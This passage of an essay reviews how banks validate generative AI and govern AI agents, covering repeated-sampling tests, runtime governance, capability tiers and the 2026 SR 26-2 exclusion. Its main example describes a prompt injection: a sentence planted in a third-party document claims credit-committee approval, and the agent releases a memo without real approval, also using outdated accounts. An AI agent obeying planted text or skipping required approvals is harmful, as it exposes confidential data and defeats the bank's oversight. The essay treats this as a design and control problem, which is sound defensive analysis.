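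The results show that these models made many errors of the kind that exact checks can catch, but not how many of those errors an embedding score or a judge would have missed. *When the Judge is Wrong*, by Sudjianto and Lau, addresses the question for judges by comparing their marks with answers from the graph. This avoids the circularity that worried Sudjianto in 2024, because the judges no longer help decide what counts as correct.

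Exact checks give validators back something close to a back-test, with a known right answer. But they work only for claims that the bank can put into a register or a rule. To judge whether a summary treats a customer's complaint fairly, the bank still needs human raters and scores calibrated to their ratings.

### Asking the same question a hundred times

Human-Calibrated Automated Testing uses many different questions. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) instead ask a model the same question many times and count the answers. They work at the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa but write in a personal capacity, and they thank Sudjianto for comments on the manuscript.

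Garcia-Lorite and Merino's paper is mostly about asking a model for the best music album, but it includes a shorter experiment that is closer to banking. A borrower earns €60,000 a year, pays €24,000 a year on debts and has missed no payments. The prompt includes the rules for classifying borrowers, under which this borrower's debt-to-income ratio of 40% means medium risk. Garcia-Lorite and Merino tested five wordings of the request at three settings of the model's randomness, with 100 runs each, on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The results depended strongly on the wording. When the model was wrong, it classified the borrower as high risk. Telling it to review the ratio did not reliably help, and some changes in wording made the results worse.

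They measure the effect of a change in wording with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each answer's share. If one wording gave 90% medium and 10% high, and another gave 60% medium and 40% high, the distance would be half of 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.3. A bank can use the same measure to see whether a model's answers have shifted since last month. Because the method uses only the answers, it also works on a vendor's model that the bank cannot inspect.

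Before counting answers, the validators have to decide how to read each one. One version of the prompt asked for the category first and an explanation after. In some responses, the model began with "High risk", worked through the ratio and then changed its answer to medium. Garcia-Lorite and Merino found that the answers to this prompt were 100% correct if they read the whole response, but not if they took the first label. A lending system that read only the first line would treat the borrower as high risk, so the right way to count depends on how the bank uses the answer.

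Repetition can also miss rare errors. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) gives a formula by which 100 independent runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 runs without a failure. Those runs cover only one borrower and one wording, so testing a whole lending policy this way would take many more. For the borrower in the example, a few lines of code would compute the ratio and apply the rules correctly every time, as Szpruch and colleagues would want. Repeated sampling is more useful where the bank needs a language model's judgment and wants to know how consistent it is.

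### Using AI to do the validating

Sudjianto's latest work on the subject appears to be about AI as a tool for validators. Garcia-Lorite and Merino cite his 2026 draft, *AI for Validation*, whose subtitle mentions ways to search for failures and ground evidence. The draft is unpublished, so it does not yet add evidence that others can examine.

Ahmadi Achachlouei shows how easily a bank could overrate such a tool. The study uses six versions of an invented credit scorecard, with five planted faults in total. Fixed tests already report three of them. Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote five scripts to imitate different kinds of AI assistant, including one that only repeats the test report and one that accepts whatever the model's developers say. Four of the five scripts had flaws like these, yet each of those four found three of the five faults. All four scored zero when Ahmadi Achachlouei counted only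 faults that the fixed tests had missed.

One missed fault was a developer's note that called the model's calibration acceptable, although one group of borrowers had 45 defaults against 20 expected. Ahmadi Achachlouei then added to the fixed tests a calibration check for each group, which caught the fault without any AI. A trial with a real AI assistant is still only planned.

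## AI agents and the 2026 exclusion of generative AI from the bank rules

An AI agent can act as well as answer a loan officer's questions. For example, it can fetch a company's accounts, calculate ratios, draft a credit memo and send it outside the bank. The memo can be accurate even if the agent skipped a required approval or opened a file it had no right to see, so testing the memo alone would miss both failures. In their April 2026 paper, Szpruch and colleagues therefore examine the whole sequence of steps, which leads them to revise the template Sudjianto had been defending.

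### Why approval before use is not enough

Under SR 11-7, a bank validated a model before using it and then reviewed it at intervals. Szpruch and colleagues think this schedule fails for agents because nobody can test every sequence of actions an agent might take. With three possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 sequences. Agents also work from ordinary language, so a small change in wording can change the sequence.

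Periodic averages can hide important failures. An agent that prepares 10,000 memos and releases five without approval has followed the approval rule 99.95% of the time. That would look excellent in a quarterly report, but each of the five could be a serious breach of confidentiality. Szpruch and colleagues want the bank to check every run as it happens and block forbidden steps before the agent takes them, which they call runtime governance.

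Many banks instead put the rules in the agent's instructions, which Szpruch and colleagues call an "illusion of control" because the language model may not follow them. In their main example, a company applies for a revolving credit facility, a loan it can draw on and repay repeatedly, and an agent prepares the memo. The bank's policy requires accounts no more than 18 months old, but the agent uses accounts that are 26 months old. A sentence planted in a third-party document says that the credit committee has approved the loan and tells the agent to release the memo, and the agent releases it. In another run, the agent reads a remark that someone confirmed approval verbally and treats it as the approval itself.

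Szpruch and colleagues would put the rules in software outside the language model. The software rejects old accounts, recalculates the ratios and blocks drafting until verified evidence supports every claim. It also prevents the memo's release until the system has recorded a person's authenticated approval, and the planted sentence cannot change that record.

Szpruch and colleagues write that this design eliminates entire classes of failure. The claim is convincing for skipped approvals, provided the software controls every route the agent could use to send a memo. It is less convincing for the memo's content, because a planted sentence exaggerating the company's prospects might still influence the draft, and accounts with the wrong date would pass the age check. The example is also invented, and they report no trial in a working bank.

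### Approving what an agent may do

In the paper, the bank approves capabilities, each a bounded set of actions with its limits and required evidence. For document retrieval, the bank would specify which sources the agent may search, how old a document may be, and what test results it requires before relying on what the agent finds. Szpruch and colleagues argue that risk comes from what the bank authorizes a system to do, and that nobody can meaningfully govern a model without knowing its use. This extends Sudjianto's earlier premise that harm depends on use.

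They also considered having a bank validate each use of an agent or approve each tool. Validating each use separately would add work with every new use, and reviewers might apply different standards. If the bank approved tools individually, it would have to start again whenever it replaced one, and it would still not know how an agent combined them.

A bank can reuse test evidence across agents that share a capability. The paper's other two examples are an agent that summarizes documents for checking customers' identities and one that reviews model validation reports. Both retrieve documents, as the credit memo agent does, so the bank can test retrieval once and apply stricter limits where mistakes are more serious. A bank with 30 agents that each use four capabilities from a catalogue of 12 would need 120 sets of capability tests if it tested every agent from scratch. If it tested each capability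 once, it would need only 12, plus a check of how each agent combines them. When one agent fails, the bank can add the failure to the tests for every agent with the same capability.

By default, the existing evidence carries over to a new agent. Reviewers then ask whether the agent has more freedom or power than earlier ones, could do more harm, takes in more outside input, or makes mistakes that are harder to undo. They also check that the bank can monitor it properly. A new capability, or a substantially new way of combining old ones, needs a full evaluation.

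The saving depends on a forecast that banks will need far fewer capabilities than agents. It also depends on stable boundaries between capabilities, but Szpruch and colleagues draw these differently within their paper. The detailed credit memo example separates drafting and release, while the later comparison of three agents combines them into one capability. Testing capabilities separately also doesn't show how they behave together. Twelve capabilities make 66 pairs, and Szpruch and colleagues list unexpected interactions among the main limitations of their approach. Because capabilities are reused, a fault that the retrieval tests miss will reach every agent that retrieves documents.

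### Five dimensions and four tiers

Szpruch and colleagues judge the risk of each use on five dimensions:

- Agency is how freely the system plans and adapts over several steps.
- Authority is what it may do, from reading a file to committing the bank to a transaction.
- Impact is the harm a failure would cause.
- Exposure is how often it runs and how much it depends on outside users, data and systems.
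- Recoverability is how easily staff can detect, contain and reverse a mistake.

Authority and impact count most, and the other three dimensions raise or lower the risk. For example, an agent that sends a letter itself has more authority than one that drafts the same letter for a loan officer to send, and its mistakes are harder to reverse. The five dimensions together determine which of four tiers an agent belongs to.

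| Tier | Typical use | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Summaries, internal search, drafts | Read-only access; a person reviews consequential steps |
| 2. Bounded workflow | Processing structured documents | Approved tools only; approval before the agent changes records or sends anything |
| 3. High-impact | Support for credit decisions, compliance work | Automatic permission checks at each step; records that let staff replay a run |
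| 4. Critical autonomous | Transactions without human involvement | No action without explicit permission; separate approval and execution; an immediate stop after a violation |

The tiers extend SR 11-7's rule that riskier models deserve closer scrutiny. But Szpruch and colleagues give no formula for combining the dimensions, so two banks could place the same agent in different tiers.

### The limits of human review

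Szpruch and colleagues doubt that a bank could avoid much of this by having a person check every step of the agent's work. The paper's companion page says more bluntly that "Human-in-the-loop fails". If agents produced 200 memos a day in 40 steps each, a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on a step would need about 67 hours to check one day's work. Reviewers also tend to see only a summary or the finished memo, and most people cannot reliably check a long record of branching decisions.

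They would have people spend their time designing the rules, setting thresholds and handling cases that the software refers to them. But people still approve some individual decisions, including the release of the credit memo. The software can prove that an authorized person approved the memo, but not that the person read it carefully. At 200 memos a day, the approval could become a formality.

### The two lines and the danger of designing what one reviews

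Szpruch and colleagues largely keep the division between the first and second lines. The first line builds the agent, runs the tests, proposes thresholds and answers for the results. The second line maintains the catalogue, sets the standard of evidence, challenges the tests and approves the remaining risk. Security and operations staff help control which tools an agent can reach and make sure nobody can bypass the records. When a business unit proposes an agent, the second line can tell the unit early which capabilities already have evidence, what their known weaknesses are and what more is needed for approval.

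This gives the second line more influence over design. Szpruch and colleagues warn that it could become the "de facto design authority" if its standards are too prescriptive. A reviewer who had specified how retrieval should work would then have to judge an agent built to that specification. If the agent failed, the reviewer would have a reason to blame the builders rather than the specification, a conflict of interest that effective challenge is supposed to prevent.

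Szpruch and colleagues want the first line to keep making its own implementation choices, but they propose no separate review of the second line's standards. Internal audit might provide one, since it already checks whether the whole system works. Audit would need staff who understand agents well enough to spot flaws in the catalogue, and such people may be hard to find outside the team that wrote it.

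Other limitations concern how well a bank carries out the plan. Gaps in the records weaken both the controls and later investigations. Thresholds can be strict enough to delay work without making it safer, or loose enough to let serious errors through. Even complete records cannot show that the underlying policy was sensible. Szpruch and colleagues warn that without a reliable catalogue and records, talk of reuse may hide "a relocation of effort rather than a reduction in it".

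### What SR 26-2 changed

In their paper of 13 April, Szpruch and colleagues wrote that the requirements in existing model risk guidance "remain binding" as AI becomes more agentic. This no longer described the American position well four days later, when the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI.

For other models, the regulators kept most of the old structure, including the three parts of validation, effective challenge, closer scrutiny where more is at stake, and validation of vendors' models. In the cover letter, the Federal Reserve attributed the revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling.

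The largest change for conventional models is that the agencies now state that failing to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A schedule that depends on the model and its use replaces the annual review.

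The agencies also say that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, rather than on how the bank organizes its risk staff. This is reasonable in that a separate department does not guarantee a good review. But some of JPMorgan's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the London Whale's office, and a bank could use the new wording to justify making reviewers less independent of the people they review.

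The definition of a model is also narrower. It now covers only "complex" quantitative methods, and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The credit memo agent falls outside SR 26-2 because it is agentic, and the calculator and approval rules that control it probably fall outside because they are too simple. The bank would have to find another basis for testing the agent and its controls.

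### The reason for the exclusion

The agencies explain the exclusion in a footnote, where they call generative and agentic AI models "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers predictive machine learning, including the card model. In the same footnote, the agencies tell banks to use their broader risk management to choose controls for anything outside the guidance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that banks' general risk management obligations still apply to generative AI.

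The novelty of these systems is a better reason to avoid detailed rules than to leave them out of a document of broad principles. The agencies say that complexity and the number of critical assumptions raise a model's inherent risk, and a new kind of system will often be complex and rest on many such assumptions. But banks might have read even non-binding principles as a checklist and spent their effort on documents that the next version of a system would make obsolete. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends the exclusion on similar grounds, arguing that no fixed framework could keep up. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* is more critical, because bankers have to work out the treatment of agents for themselves.

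In its April bulletin, the OCC promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have issued it.

By June 2026, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI. State attorneys general pressed Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

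On 4 November, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), its own framework for examiners. The title follows an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence, and the framework covers ordinary banking uses such as credit decisions and customer service. The OCC suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, the power the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This is consistent with the tiers of Szpruch and colleagues, in which authority and impact count most.

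The OCC also brings back part of the discipline that the April guidance had withheld from these systems. Some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for them, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work. A different frequency makes sense for a system that changes every month, but letting banks adapt the independence is more worrying because effective challenge depends on it. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains that the OCC sets no new expectations for banks and does not expect them to assess themselves against the framework.

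### Is a generative system a model?

There are arguments against applying ordinary model validation to generative AI besides its newness. A card model has one use, but the same language model might summarize complaints, write code and answer questions about lending policy. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of such multi-purpose systems. Validators have to judge a model against its intended use, and a general system has no single one. Its output is also usually text, while both the 2011 and the 2026 definitions of a model require a quantitative estimate.

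Whether generative AI fits the definition of a model is debatable. A language model estimates the probability of each next word, so it does produce quantitative estimates, even if the loan officer never sees them. The agencies also call generative and agentic AI "models" in the footnote that excludes them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Wells Fargo had already applied the parts of SR 11-7 to generative AI before the exclusion, which shows that a bank can organize the work this way but not that the resulting tests are good enough.

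Szpruch and colleagues have a better answer to the problem of generality. They accept that a bank cannot judge a language model apart from its use, so they have the bank approve capabilities instead. For example, the bank can test whether an agent retrieves the right accounts for a credit memo. To handle rapid change, they would have the bank repeat the relevant tests whenever the model, a tool or the instructions change. This could be expensive. If all 12 capabilities in the earlier example used the same language model, one update from the vendor could require the bank to retest all of them.

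How a bank tests and controls an AI agent matters more than whether it calls the agent a model or software. If the bank tests only the agent's written answers, it will miss a skipped approval, even if it classifies the agent as a model. A bank that classifies the agent as software can still keep most of what Sudjianto wanted from model risk management by limiting what the agent can do and letting independent reviewers stop it. Still, the label can determine which department reviews the agent and whether that department has the power to reject it. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners have tools for making sure these systems operate safely, even without new federal rules, but this option exists only where there are examiners.

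### Challenge without a supervisor

A hospital could borrow much of the 2026 design. It might put an agent that drafts discharge letters in a low tier and one that orders drugs in a high tier, and require the right approval on record before either one acts. But it would need its own measure of harm, because SR 26-2 defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, and a wrong drug order can injure a patient without costing the hospital anything.

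Giving reviewers the power to reject an AI agent is harder. The university teaching and testing tools that Sudjianto called for in 2024 would make reviewers more competent, but would do much less to improve their incentives or increase their influence. Even a well-trained reviewer with excellent software cannot stop a drug-ordering agent if the head of the department wants it and the hospital's managers side with the department.

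Lawsuits and insurance could supply some of the missing pressure. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found a 978% rise in American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, and significant gaps in standard insurance policies. The percentage doesn't show how common such suits are, since there may have been very few in 2021. A hospital that could not insure an agent without an independent review would have a reason to listen to its reviewers. Lawsuits are a poorer substitute for an examiner than insurance is, because they usually come after the harm and depend on someone noticing it.

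Banks may soon provide some evidence on whether effective challenge can survive with less outside pressure. Most banks with $30 billion or less in assets now fall outside the general scope of SR 26-2, and larger banks can depart from it without being criticized for that alone. If their validators keep rejecting models that business units want, effective challenge will have survived. The comparison with a hospital would still be imperfect, because examiners continue to visit these banks and can act when poor model risk management makes a bank unsafe.
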